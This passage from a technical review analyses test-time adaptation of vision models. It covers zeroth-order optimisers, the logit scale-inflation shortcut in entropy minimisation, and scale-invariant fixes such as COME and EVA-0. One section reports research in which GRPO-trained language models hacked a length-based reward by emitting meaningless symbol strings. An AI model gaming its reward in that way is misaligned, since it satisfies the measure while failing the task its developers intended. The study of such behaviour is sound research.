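When there are thousands of parameters, even an average of several draws points almost at right angles to the true gradient. *ZOTTA* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared zeroth-order estimates with backpropagation gradients for all the normalisation parameters of ViT-Base, about 38,000 numbers. The cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed close to zero. This is expected for an unbiased estimate, which should have a similarity of about 0.01 with five draws, the default in *ZOTTA*. Over many steps, the errors partly cancel because they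 differ each time, while the small component along the gradient adds up. In the *EVA-0* experiments, the similarity rose from 0.015 to 0.190 when each image in a batch had its own random vector instead of sharing one.

### Evolving a population of candidates

Niu and colleagues took another route in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*. Their method, FOA (forward-optimisation adaptation), uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which maintains a normal distribution over possible solutions and shifts it towards those with a low loss. FOA leaves the weights of a vision transformer unchanged and adapts three prompts, which are extra input vectors that enter the network beside the image patches. Each prompt has 768 entries in ViT-Base, so the search covers 2,304 numbers. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

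1. It draws 28 candidate sets of prompts from the distribution $m + \tau\,\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$, where $m$ is the current centre, $\tau$ the overall step size and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix that sets the shape of the search.
2. It runs the batch through the model once with each candidate and computes the loss.
3. It ranks the candidates by loss.
4. It moves $m$ towards the best candidates, reshapes $\Sigma$ so that directions that recently succeeded become more likely, and adjusts $\tau$.
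5. It takes the predictions for the batch from the candidate with the lowest loss.

The size of the matrix $\Sigma$ limits the method to searching over relatively few numbers. It has about 5.3 million entries for 2,304 numbers, and would have more than 1.4 billion for the 38,000 normalisation parameters that Tent updates.

Two of these steps could favour shortcuts if the loss is entropy alone. Step 5 selects the most confident of 28 sets of predictions, whether or not the confidence is justified. Step 4 could stretch the search in any direction that repeatedly lowers the entropy, including one that enlarges the logits. Both claims are inferences from the algorithm.

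### How a shortcut gradient turns into noise

Chen and colleagues' proof concerns SPSA. In the two-parameter example, the large gradient of 3 made the estimate for the other parameter unreliable. Their Proposition 1 generalises this to any number of parameters.

Let $e_s$ be a direction of length one in parameter space that leads to a shortcut, such as the change to the scales and shifts that enlarges all the logits. Split the true gradient $g$ into a part of size $A$ along this direction and a remainder $g_m$ at right angles to it:

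$$g = A\,e_s + g_m$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the SPSA estimate is $\hat{g} = (g \cdot u + \xi)\,u$, where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\xi$ is random error in the measured slope, with mean zero. Now take any direction $v$ of length one at right angles to $e_s$. Write $u_s$ and $u_v$ for the components of $u$ along $e_s$ and $v$. The estimate along $v$ is

$$v \cdot \hat{g} = A\,u_s u_v + (g_m \cdot u)\,u_v + \xi\,u_v$$

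The first term has mean zero because $u_s$ and $u_v$ are independent and each has mean zero. The last term also has mean zero. The middle term has mean $v \cdot g_m$, the true gradient along $v$, so the estimate is unbiased.

The variance of the first term is $A^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_s^2]\,\mathbb{E}[u_v^2] = A^2$. This term is uncorrelated with the other two, since neither of them contains $u_s$, so the variances add:

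$$\mathbb{E}[v \cdot \hat{g}] = v \cdot g_m, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v \cdot \hat{g}) \ge A^2$$

A shortcut gradient of size $A$ adds variance $A^2$ in every direction orthogonal to it. Backpropagation computes $v \cdot g_m$ exactly, however large $A$ is.

Suppose the shortcut gradient has size 10, the useful gradient has size 1 and lies in a single direction, and there is no loss noise. The variance is then $10^2 + 2 \cdot 1^2 = 102$ along the useful direction and $2 \cdot 10^2 + 1^2 = 201$ along the shortcut direction. The table gives results for a single draw, where the signal-to-noise ratio is the mean divided by the standard deviation.

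| Direction | Mean | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Draws with the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, $A = 10$ | 10 | 14.2 | 0.71 | 97% |
| Useful, $A = 10$ | 1 | 10.1 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Useful, $A = 0$ | 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 100% |

When the shortcut is present, a single draw almost always moves the parameters further into it, but moves them the right way along the useful direction only slightly more than half the time.

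Averaging over $k$ draws multiplies each ratio by $\sqrt{k}$. With the shortcut present, it would take 51 draws, or 102 forward passes with two-sided SPSA, to raise the useful direction's ratio to what a single draw gives without the shortcut. Repeated updates have a similar effect. One corruption of ImageNet-C fills 782 batches of 64 images. If the gradient stayed constant over all of them, the accumulated movement would have a ratio of about 2.8 along the useful direction and 20 along the shortcut. The useful movement would eventually be distinguishable from noise, but its relative error would be much larger than the shortcut's.

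### From noise to shortcut learning

The proof does not depend on $e_s$ leading to a shortcut. Any large component of the gradient, including a useful one, adds noise in the other directions. If the useful gradient had size 10 and the shortcut gradient size 1, SPSA would move reliably along the useful direction and erratically along the shortcut. The proposition is therefore a problem for adaptation only where the shortcut dominates the gradient, which depends on the model, the images and the loss.

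The average movement is also the same for both optimisers. In the example, backpropagation moves ten times as far along the shortcut as along the useful direction, and so does SPSA on average, but backpropagation makes the small useful movement accurately every time. SPSA would rely more on the shortcut only if its noise destroyed useful progress while leaving most of the scale inflation intact. This is plausible because enlarging the logits lowers the entropy of almost every image, whatever the state of the weights, whereas correcting the boundary between two classes takes a coordinated change that random steps can undo. However, the link between variance and shortcut learning is an inference that needs to be tested experimentally.

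The proposition doesn't cover CMA-ES, because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the losses, but it faces a similar difficulty. With the gradient from the example, the ranking depends on ten times each candidate's component along the shortcut plus its component along the useful direction. The correlation between the loss and the useful component then has a magnitude of only about 0.1, so the best-ranked candidates are nearly a random sample in their useful component.

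Convergence theory is more favourable to zeroth-order methods, but it concerns only the loss. In Wang and Wang's analysis, the noise term grows with $r/n$, where $n$ is the number of draws and $r$ is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably. In *CAZO*, Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature for a small module added to ViT-Base and found an effective rank of about 12, with the 20 most curved directions accounting for more than 96% of the total curvature. SPSA may therefore lower the loss at a reasonable rate despite the many parameters.

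A model can meet such a guarantee by enlarging its logits to lower its entropy, without improving its predictions. Random movement in the flat directions doesn't harm the loss, but it may lower accuracy, which can differ by ten points or more between models with nearly equal entropies.

### Entropy at a fixed logit norm

To find out how each optimiser lowers the entropy, Chen and colleagues adapted ViT-Base once with backpropagation and once with a zeroth-order method. They then computed a logit-normalised entropy, which removes the effect of scale. To do this, they rescaled each image's logits to a length of 32.44, the average logit norm of the source model, before applying softmax. If an update only enlarged the logits, the ordinary entropy would fall but the normalised entropy would stay the same.

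| Measure | Unadapted | Backpropagation | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35.6% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Entropy | 3.39 | 1.50 | 2.43 |
| Logit norm | 32.44 | 40.16 | 37.10 |
| Logit-normalised entropy | 3.33 | 2.65 | 3.20 |
| Cosine similarity to source logits | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Backpropagation reduced the entropy by 1.89 and the normalised entropy by 0.68, so about 36% of the reduction remains at a fixed norm. The zeroth-order run reduced them by 0.96 and 0.13, so only about 14% remains. The last row, which compares each image's logits before and after adaptation, shows that the zeroth-order run also changed their direction less. Chen and colleagues conclude that zeroth-order optimisation lowers the entropy mainly by enlarging the logits.

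The two runs stop at very different entropies, which weakens this comparison. Backpropagation may also have enlarged the logits first and changed their direction later, in which case the zeroth-order run would just be earlier on the same path. A separate plot in the study addresses this by comparing the optimisers at similar entropies, where the zeroth-order run has the larger logit norm.

However, the plot and the table may use different images. The plot is captioned as showing Gaussian corruption, presumably Gaussian noise. The table is captioned as showing "Gaussian blur", which isn't one of the 15 standard corruptions. Its unadapted accuracy of 35.6% matches the study's result for glass blur, whereas the same model scores 56.8% on Gaussian noise.

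The accuracies also complicate the conclusion. The zeroth-order run gained 11.1 percentage points while its entropy fell by 0.96, and backpropagation gained 19.7 points while its entropy fell by 1.89, so the zeroth-order run gained slightly more accuracy per unit of entropy reduction. Scaling up the logits cannot correct a prediction, so the zeroth-order run must have changed them in useful ways that barely affect the normalised entropy.

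The measure itself could be part of the explanation. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits can inflate their norm. Rescaling to a fixed norm would then shrink the differences between classes and make the normalised entropy look higher than it should.

In the same study, making the entropy independent of the logit norm raised the zeroth-order method's accuracy. This is more direct evidence that scale inflation had been lowering it. Backpropagation also gains from the scale-invariant objective in some settings, so this result alone doesn't establish that zeroth-order methods are more exposed.

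### Entropy alone as the objective

A fairer test of the optimiser would keep the model, the adjustable parameters and the loss the same. Niu and colleagues ran such a comparison on ViT-Base over the 15 corruptions at severity 5. They combined two sets of parameters with two optimisers, and the loss was either entropy alone or entropy with feature alignment, a term that pulls the statistics of the test features towards those of the source data. The unadapted model has 55.5% accuracy and a 10.5% calibration error.

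| Parameters | Optimiser | Accuracy, entropy only | Calibration error, entropy only | Accuracy, with alignment | Calibration error, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation layers | Gradient descent | 59.6% | 18.5% | 70.5% | 7.9% |
| Normalisation layers | CMA-ES | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Prompts | Gradient descent | 50.7% | 18.4% | 64.6% | 3.7% |
| Prompts | CMA-ES | 44.9% | 36.8% | 65.4% | 3.3% |

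CMA-ES fails on the normalisation layers with either loss, so the number of dimensions alone is enough to make it fail. The calibration errors show that the two failures differ. When almost every prediction is wrong, the calibration error is close to the model's average confidence. With entropy alone, the model was therefore about 99% confident in predictions no better than guesses, which is what a shortcut would produce. With alignment added, it was equally inaccurate but had very little confidence.

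The results for the prompts are the best evidence that a gradient-free optimiser is more exposed. With alignment, CMA-ES did slightly better than gradient descent. With entropy alone, it did 5.8 points worse and had twice the calibration error. CMA-ES was thus worse only with the loss that allows shortcuts. Gradient descent on the prompts also fell below the unadapted model, so backpropagation did not prevent the drop. Without measurements of the logit norm or the predicted classes, these results can't distinguish scale inflation from class collapse.

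Noise is unlikely to be the main reason FOA fails under entropy alone. If it were, accuracy should improve with more candidates per batch, because they make the search more reliable. Niu and colleagues report such an improvement with alignment, from 59.6% with two candidates to 66.3% with 28, in runs that also shift the final features towards the source data. With entropy alone, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 58.8% with two forward passes per image to around 55% with larger budgets. Searching more thoroughly for low entropy made the predictions worse, which suggests that the problem is the loss or the choice of the most confident candidate.

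The damage is much greater in long runs. Chen and colleagues tested entropy-only FOA against Tent under two protocols, one with a reset before each corruption and the other continual.

| Method | ViT-Base, resets | ViT-Base, continual | ResNet50-GN, resets | ResNet50-GN, continual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.5% | 55.5% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 59.6% | 63.1% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| FOA, entropy only | 55.9% | 22.3% | 35.1% | 16.4% |

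In the continual run on ViT-Base, entropy-only FOA improved on the unadapted model for the three noise corruptions, with accuracies of 58.2%, 60.0% and 61.1%. It dropped to 40.1% on defocus blur and 10.5% on glass blur, and stayed at or below 17% after that. Tent stayed at 50% or higher throughout. With alignment in its loss, FOA averaged 66.6% in the same stream.

Chen and colleagues report 55.9% with resets, well above the 44.9% that Niu and colleagues report for prompts, CMA-ES and entropy. Part of the gap may come from FOA's feature-shifting step, which Chen and colleagues' settings include and Niu and colleagues left out of that comparison. On quantised versions of ViT-Base, where a method like FOA is most needed, entropy alone gave 50.8% at 8 bits and 47.5% at 6 bits, compared with 54.1% and 47.7% for the unadapted models.

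Zeroth-order methods also do poorly in the *CAZO* study when entropy is the only objective. CAZO keeps a running average of the squared gradient estimate for each parameter and perturbs a parameter less if this average is large. In supplementary experiments on ViT-Base, Zhang and colleagues compared CAZO with FOA and with ordinary two-sided SPSA, which used 20 draws per update.

| Method | Entropy only | Entropy with alignment |
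|---|---|---|
| FOA | 44.9% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary two-sided SPSA | 47.3% | 62.9% |
| CAZO | 56.5% | 69.0% |

Of the three, only CAZO exceeds the unadapted 55.5% with entropy alone, and only by a point. Its advantage over ordinary SPSA is consistent with Proposition 1. If the perturbation along the shortcut has variance $\sigma_s^2$ instead of 1, the noise the shortcut adds elsewhere shrinks from $A^2$ to $A^2\sigma_s^2$. But CAZO adjusts parameters one at a time, and scale inflation can be spread over many of them, so the gain could equally come from a general reduction in noise.

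Slow learning accounts for some of the gap between zeroth-order methods and backpropagation. Zhang and colleagues compared SPSA, a zeroth-order method, with backpropagation over equal numbers of updates, once on unlabelled test data and once with labels. Backpropagation learned faster in both cases. With labels, giving every image the same class raises the loss, so class collapse can't explain why SPSA was slower there. But slow learning alone would leave a model near its unadapted accuracy. Ordinary SPSA with entropy alone ended eight points below that accuracy, so its updates must have harmed the model, either through a shortcut or through random weight drift.

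### Results that favour gradient-free optimisers

On ResNet50-GN, entropy-only FOA did better than Tent in both protocols. In the continual run, Tent failed from the second corruption onwards, while FOA still scored 39.2% on snow, the eighth. FOA then dropped to 12.7% on frost and was below 10% on every later corruption. That it failed later than Tent suggests that gradient-free optimisers are not always more exposed.

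The two methods change different parts of the network, which may matter more than how they search. Tent can enlarge the logits almost directly through the normalisation layers. FOA's version for this network trains only a small filter in front of the input, so it can affect the logits only through frozen layers. The same difference confounds the comparison on ViT-Base, where FOA adapts prompts and did worse.

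In *ZOTTA*, Zhang and colleagues report a clear gain from a zeroth-order method using entropy alone as the objective. They updated only the roughly 9,200 normalisation parameters in three early layers of ViT-Base, with five draws per batch. Accuracy rose from 55.5% to 60.6%, slightly above Tent's 59.6%. Tent collapsed on fog but averaged 63.7% over the other 14 corruptions.

The contrast with the *CAZO* study is harder to explain. Ordinary SPSA with entropy alone scored 47.3% in that study, although it used four times as many draws as *ZOTTA* and the added module had only a little over 3,000 weights. Its gradient estimate should have been less noisy by the usual measure, so it should have done better than *ZOTTA*. The choice of which layers to change, and how, therefore seems to matter at least as much as the variance of the gradient estimate.

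*ZOTTA* also tests Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers questions about images. On difficult questions from MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, entropy minimisation raised accuracy from 34.7% to 38.9% with the zeroth-order method and to 39.6% with Tent. These percentages would fit a test of 144 questions. If so, the two optimisers differ by one correct answer, and each gains about six over the unadapted model. This result gives no sign that the zeroth-order method was more exposed to shortcut solutions, but the test is too small to rule it out.

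### Evolution strategies and reward hacking

The strongest contrary claim comes from language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with billions of parameters without backpropagation, and found that their method exploited flaws in the reward less often than reinforcement learning did. Their evolution strategy is simpler than CMA-ES and closely related to SPSA. In each iteration it does the following:

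1. It creates 30 copies of the model and adds independent normal noise to all the parameters of each.
2. Each copy answers the training prompts, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), and receives a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the 30 copies from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It multiplies each copy's noise by its standardised reward, averages the results and adds a small multiple of this average to the original parameters.

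In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions concisely. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, so a wrong answer of the right length scored as well as a correct one. They compared the evolution strategy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. To detect side effects, they measured KL divergence, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model.

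| Method | KL penalty | Mean reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none reported |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none reported |
| Evolution strategy, smaller noise | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | none reported |
| Evolution strategy, larger noise | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | none reported |

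Each row covers four runs of 1,000 iterations, and the averages exclude runs that hacked the reward. In those runs, GRPO produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A large enough KL divergence penalty prevented this, while the evolution strategy needed no penalty. The evolution strategy's rewards varied less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008, compared with 0.038 or more for GRPO. Eight runs on one task are still limited evidence for a general claim about reward hacking.

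This result has limited relevance to test-time adaptation. The reward comes from outside the model because it uses the length of a known correct answer. Scale inflation doesn't change which token is most likely, so it can't change the answers in step 2 or increase the reward. Both methods in the comparison also rely on estimated gradients. GRPO uses backpropagation, but it estimates the gradient of the reward from sampled answers, so its updates are noisy too.

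Qiu and colleagues' explanation doesn't carry over to entropy either. They propose that an evolution strategy resists reward hacking because it averages the rewards of 30 perturbed copies of a model, and the neighbours of a model that hacks the reward usually score poorly. This may well hold when the hack is a string of meaningless symbols that happens to have the right length. But entropy falls steadily as the logits grow, so if enlarging them somewhat lowers the loss, enlarging them a little more or a little less does too. Averaging over a neighbourhood would therefore not filter out scale inflation.

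Qiu and colleagues suggest that future work use an evolution strategy to fine-tune a language model without labels, with measures of the model's own confidence as the reward. This proposed experiment is the closest to test-time adaptation.

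## Removing scale from the objective

Scale inflation is possible because entropy depends on the length of the logit vector as well as its direction. One remedy is to keep the length from influencing the updates, so that only a change of direction can lower the loss. The term "scale-invariant" covers at least three ways of doing this. In the formulas below, $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$ is the direction of an image's logit vector $z$.

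- The loss can ignore the length. It computes the entropy from $R\,\hat z$, where $R$ is a constant chosen in advance, so every positive multiple of $z$ has the same loss.
- The loss can block the gradient through the length. It computes the entropy from $\mathrm{sg}(\lVert z\rVert)\,\hat z$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a computed number as a constant during backpropagation. The loss still falls if the logits grow, but backpropagation no longer pushes them to grow.
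- The loss can pin the length to a reference. It computes the entropy from $r\,\hat z$, where $r$ comes from the model's own outputs. Outputs that share the same $r$ can differ only in direction, but $r$ itself can change during a run.

Only the first is scale-invariant in the strict sense that doubling all of a model's logits would leave its weight updates unchanged. With the other two, larger logits still mean more confident predictions, and the updates fade as the entropy approaches zero. None of the three prevents class collapse, because a model can still produce logits that point in the same direction for every image.

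Changing the entropy formula doesn't remove scale. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, use a generalised entropy with an adjustable exponent $q$:

$$H_q(p) = \frac{1}{1-q}\Big(\sum_c p_c^{\,q} - 1\Big)$$

Tsallis entropy, which approaches Shannon entropy as $q$ approaches 1, has been used to correct for class bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when selecting the most reliable of several altered copies of an image. As a training loss, it would still reward larger logits. With $q = 0.5$, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) lowers the entropy from 1.22 to 0.80.

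### The uncertainty mass in COME

The best-known method of the second kind is COME, short for "conservatively minimising entropy" (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary entropy is low only when the model assigns most of its probability to one class, even if the image is unreadable or shows something outside the known classes. COME therefore adds an uncertainty mass, a quantity from subjective logic (a theory of reasoning with incomplete evidence), so that the model's output can also represent uncertainty.

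COME treats $e^{z_k} - 1$ as the evidence for class $k$. It divides a total mass of one between a belief $b_k$ in each of the $C$ classes and an overall uncertainty $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{e^{z_k} - 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}$$

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, $S$ is 11.1. The beliefs in cat, dog and fox are 0.58, 0.15 and 0, and the uncertainty is 0.27. COME minimises the entropy of all these masses together:

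$$H_{\text{COME}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} b_k \ln b_k - u \ln u$$

In the example this is 0.96. It can fall because the belief in "cat" grows or because the uncertainty grows. The method still predicts the softmax probabilities, so it works on an existing classifier without retraining.

Unlike softmax probabilities, the uncertainty mass depends on the absolute level of the logits. The logits (3, 2, 1) give the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0), but an uncertainty of 0.10 instead of 0.27. The formula also fails for negative logits, because the evidence is then negative and the logarithm of the belief is undefined.

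Zhang and colleagues expected the new loss to be insufficient on its own. A trained classifier usually has much more belief in its top class than uncertainty, so minimising the entropy would mostly increase that belief. They therefore wanted $u$ to stay within a distance $\delta$ of its value in the source model. Since such a constraint is awkward to enforce in a neural network, they looked for a simpler quantity to control and chose the logit norm. Their Lemma 1 is meant to justify this choice. For the Euclidean norm, it reads

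$$\frac{C}{\lVert z\rVert + \ln C} \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{C^{3/2}}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

These bounds are wrong for $u$ as defined above. For (3, 2, 1) the lower bound is 0.62, while $u$ is 0.10. The proof replaces $C/S$ with $C/\ln S$. Without that substitution, the same argument gives

$$e^{-\lVert z\rVert} \;\le\; u \;\le\; C\,e^{-\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt{C}}$$

for positive logits, which holds in the example (0.02 and 0.35). With many classes, however, the corrected bounds say almost nothing. For 1,000 classes and a norm of 32.44, the average for ViT-Base in the EVA-0 measurements, they are about $10^{-14}$ and 358, although $u$ cannot exceed 1 when all logits are positive. Controlling the norm therefore does not keep the uncertainty near its source value.

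The same substitution affects Theorem 1 in the study, which limits the confidence for each image based on its initial uncertainty. The definitions also give a simpler limit. If no belief is negative, the top class has a probability of at most $1 - u(C-1)/C$, so with 1,000 classes an image with $u = 0.6$ cannot exceed a confidence of about 0.40. This would protect unreadable images if $u$ stayed high during adaptation, but the final version of COME doesn't force it to.

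### Removing the radial part of the gradient

The final version of COME splits the logits into a direction and a length and applies a stop-gradient to the length:

$$\tilde z = n\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad n = \mathrm{sg}(\lVert z\rVert)$$

The number $n$ equals the current norm, so $\tilde z$ equals $z$ and the loss value does not change. Only the backward pass is different. Since backpropagation treats $n$ as a constant, the derivative of $\tilde z$ is

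$$\frac{\partial \tilde z}{\partial z} = n\left(\frac{I}{\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^3}\right) = I - \hat z \hat z^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde z$, the gradient that reaches the original logits is

$$\big(I - \hat z \hat z^\top\big)\,g = g - (\hat z \cdot g)\,\hat z$$

The subtracted term is the radial part of $g$, which is parallel to the logits $z$, so the remainder is orthogonal to $z$. For the ordinary entropy of the logits (2, 1, 0), plain gradient descent moves them in the direction (0.283, −0.141, −0.142), which increases their norm. Removing the radial part changes the direction to (0.113, −0.226, −0.142), whose inner product with (2, 1, 0) is zero.

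If the classifier head has no bias, the loss now has zero slope along a joint scaling of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the last normalisation layer, for every image. The logit norm can still grow for two reasons. A step $d$ at right angles to the logits $z$ lengthens $z$ slightly, since $\lVert z + d\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2$. An update computed from one image also changes the logits of other images through the shared weights, and the stop-gradient does not control the direction of those changes.

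The idea comes from LogitNorm, a 2022 method by Wei and colleagues for supervised training. Zhang and colleagues explain that LogitNorm normalises the logits during training to reduce overconfidence, then multiplies the resulting direction by a constant. Its loss is therefore of the first kind, which ignores the length of the logit vector. COME instead restores each image's own norm, so there is no constant to choose.

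### COME's results

Zhang and colleagues replaced the entropy with COME in several existing methods and changed no other settings. The table gives average accuracies for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where their unadapted model scored 39.8%. EATA is ETA with a penalty on changing important weights. Niu and colleagues' SAR discards high-entropy images and seeks flat regions of the loss.

| Method | Resets, entropy | Resets, COME | Continual, entropy | Continual, COME |
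|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8% | 61.2% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| EATA | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.2% | 66.3% |
| SAR | 54.2% | 64.2% | 30.4% | 65.1% |

COME improved every method and added almost no running time (Tent took 130 seconds with COME and 129 without). With resets, about two thirds of Tent's gain from COME came from snow and frost, where Tent alone failed. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 58.7% on snow and from 28.6% to 61.2% on frost, while the gain on the other 13 corruptions averaged about 3.5 points.

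COME's largest gain in the table, 34.8 points, appears to be over a version of SAR without its usual safeguard. SAR normally resets the model when it detects a collapse, but the continual run seems to have left this step out.

Zhang and colleagues also tested streams in which half the images belonged to none of the known classes. COME raised Tent's accuracy on the other half from 68.6% to 71.0%. The researchers also measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from errors and unknown objects, using a false positive rate for which lower is better. Tent alone raised this rate slightly, from the unadapted model's 66.3% to 68.3%, while Tent with COME lowered it to 61.6%.

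An ablation on Tent shows which part of the method is responsible for the gain.

| Loss | Stop-gradient on the norm | Mean accuracy | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | no | 52.8% | 10.6% |
| Entropy with uncertainty mass | no | 52.7% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary entropy | yes | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| Entropy with uncertainty mass | yes | 61.2% | 51.7% |

The stop-gradient alone gave 8.1 of the 8.4 points, and the uncertainty mass had no effect without it. Adding the uncertainty mass to the stop-gradient hardly changed the mean but doubled the accuracy on the worst corruption. It seems to lower accuracy on the other corruptions. Excluding the worst corruption in each of the last two rows, the average is 63.4% without the uncertainty mass and 61.9% with it. The stop-gradient is therefore the part to add first, and it takes only one line of code.

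### Retests on other networks

Chen and colleagues compared ZeroSiam with a version of COME built on DeYO, the entropy method that discards unreliable images. They used five networks, three of them small. The table shows average accuracies over the 15 corruptions at severity 5, with images sorted by class.

| Network | Unadapted | DeYO | DeYO with COME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 29.9% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
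| ViT-Small | 22.9% | 43.1% | 41.4% |
| ResNet50-GN | 30.6% | 43.9% | 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.7% | 33.2% | 43.9% |
| Swin-Tiny | 31.3% | 36.5% | 38.3% |

COME clearly helped on ConvNeXt-Tiny, made little difference on ViT-Base, and removed all of DeYO's gain on ResNet50-GN. On ViT-Small, it failed completely on the three noise corruptions, although the average does not show this. It scored 0.2% on them, compared with 1.8% for the unadapted model. DeYO without COME scored 0.1% and Tent 0.3%, so COME did not cause the failure, but it did not prevent it. ZeroSiam reached 26.5% on the same images.

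The failure does not depend on image order, since COME scored 0.3% on noise with the images shuffled. In a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions, COME scored lower than the unadapted model on ConvNeXt-Tiny (23.7% against 34.7%) and Swin-Tiny (19.1% against 31.3%). DeYO alone scored 27.8% and 29.0% respectively. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and COME might do better with other settings. Even so, the failures show that a stop-gradient on the norm does not make entropy minimisation safe when the source model is very inaccurate.

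On ResNet50-GN, COME's accuracy stayed within half a point of the unadapted model's in each of the four groups of corruptions. The uncertainty mass may explain this. If the network's logits are low overall, there is little evidence for any class, so nearly all the mass is on uncertainty from the start. The entropy is then already low, and there is little left to minimize. Measuring $S$ before the first update would show whether this is the case.

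### Rescaling without backpropagation

A stop-gradient doesn't change the loss values, so it has no effect on a zeroth-order method, which uses only those values. If a perturbation enlarges the logits, it lowers the loss, and the optimiser moves towards it just as it would with ordinary entropy.

EVA-0 therefore changes the loss values themselves. Two-sided SPSA gives it two logit vectors for each image, $o^+$ and $o^-$, and it uses the length of their average as a common norm:

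$$\bar r = \left\lVert \frac{o^+ + o^-}{2} \right\rVert, \qquad s(o) = \frac{\bar r}{\lVert o\rVert + \epsilon}\,o$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. EVA-0 applies $s$ to both vectors, subtracts a running average of past outputs to counter class collapse (decentering), and then computes the two entropies. Apart from decentering, the method is of the third kind, with $\bar r$ as the reference.

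Suppose the undisturbed logits are $z = (2, 1, 0)$ and the disturbance changes only their scale, so that $o^+ = 1.1z$ and $o^- = 0.9z$. Their average is $z$, which has a length of 2.24. Rescaling both outputs to this length gives (2, 1, 0) in each case, so their entropies are equal. The second row of the table shows a disturbance that changes only the logit for "dog".

| $o^+$ | $o^-$ | Plain entropies | Difference | Rescaled entropies | Difference |
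|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 1.1, 0 | 1.8, 0.9, 0 | 0.790, 0.874 | 0.085 | 0.832, 0.832 | 0 |
| 2, 0.8, 0 | 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.802, 0.858 | 0.056 | 0.784, 0.873 | 0.089 |

Rescaling makes the objective ignore pure changes of scale while still responding to changes in the proportions between logits. This helps with the noise problem in Proposition 1. With plain entropy and EVA-0's disturbance size of 0.06, the first row would give a measured slope of $-0.085/0.12$, or about −0.71. The optimiser would multiply the whole random vector by this slope, including the entries unrelated to scale, which would add noise to the update. With rescaling, the slope is zero, so the update contains none of this noise.

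However, the reference changes over time. If random steps enlarge the logits, the next $\bar r$ is larger too, and EVA-0 computes the next entropies at that larger scale. The objective no longer rewards growth, but it doesn't reverse growth that has already happened. EVA-0 relies on a separate pull towards the source weights to limit this drift.

### A loophole: adding a constant to every logit

Both remedies measure scale by the Euclidean norm, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which may leave a loophole. The argument below is an inference from the formulas, and experiments are needed to show how much the loophole matters in practice.

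Suppose the two disturbed outputs in EVA-0 are (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). They give the same probabilities, so both have a plain entropy of 0.83. Their norms are 2.24 and 3.74, and the common norm is 2.96. Rescaling turns the first into (2.65, 1.32, 0) and the second into (2.37, 1.58, 0.79). This changes the gap between neighbouring logits from 1 to 1.32 in the first output and 0.79 in the second, so the entropies become 0.69 and 0.92. The optimiser would therefore move towards the first output, although it is no better than the second.

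In general, the squared norm has two parts:

$$\lVert z\rVert^2 = \lVert z - m\mathbf{1}\rVert^2 + C m^2$$

where $m$ is the mean logit and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Only the first part affects the probabilities. At a fixed total length, moving $m$ towards zero leaves more length for the differences and so lowers the entropy. The gain ends when the mean reaches zero, so this shortcut is limited, whereas scale inflation can continue indefinitely.

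The stop-gradient has the same weakness when the loss is ordinary entropy. In the earlier example, plain descent on (2, 1, 0) widened the gap between "cat" and "fox" at a rate of 0.424. Removing the radial part reduced this to 0.255 and lowered the mean logit. The norm stays constant to first order, but 60% of the push that enlarges the differences survives. The surviving share is

$$\frac{C m^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

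which is $3 \cdot 1^2/5$ here. It is zero if the logits have a mean of zero. With the logits (1, 0, −1), which give the same probabilities, the stop-gradient would remove the whole push. COME's own loss also depends on the mean logit through the uncertainty mass, so this exact share does not apply to it.

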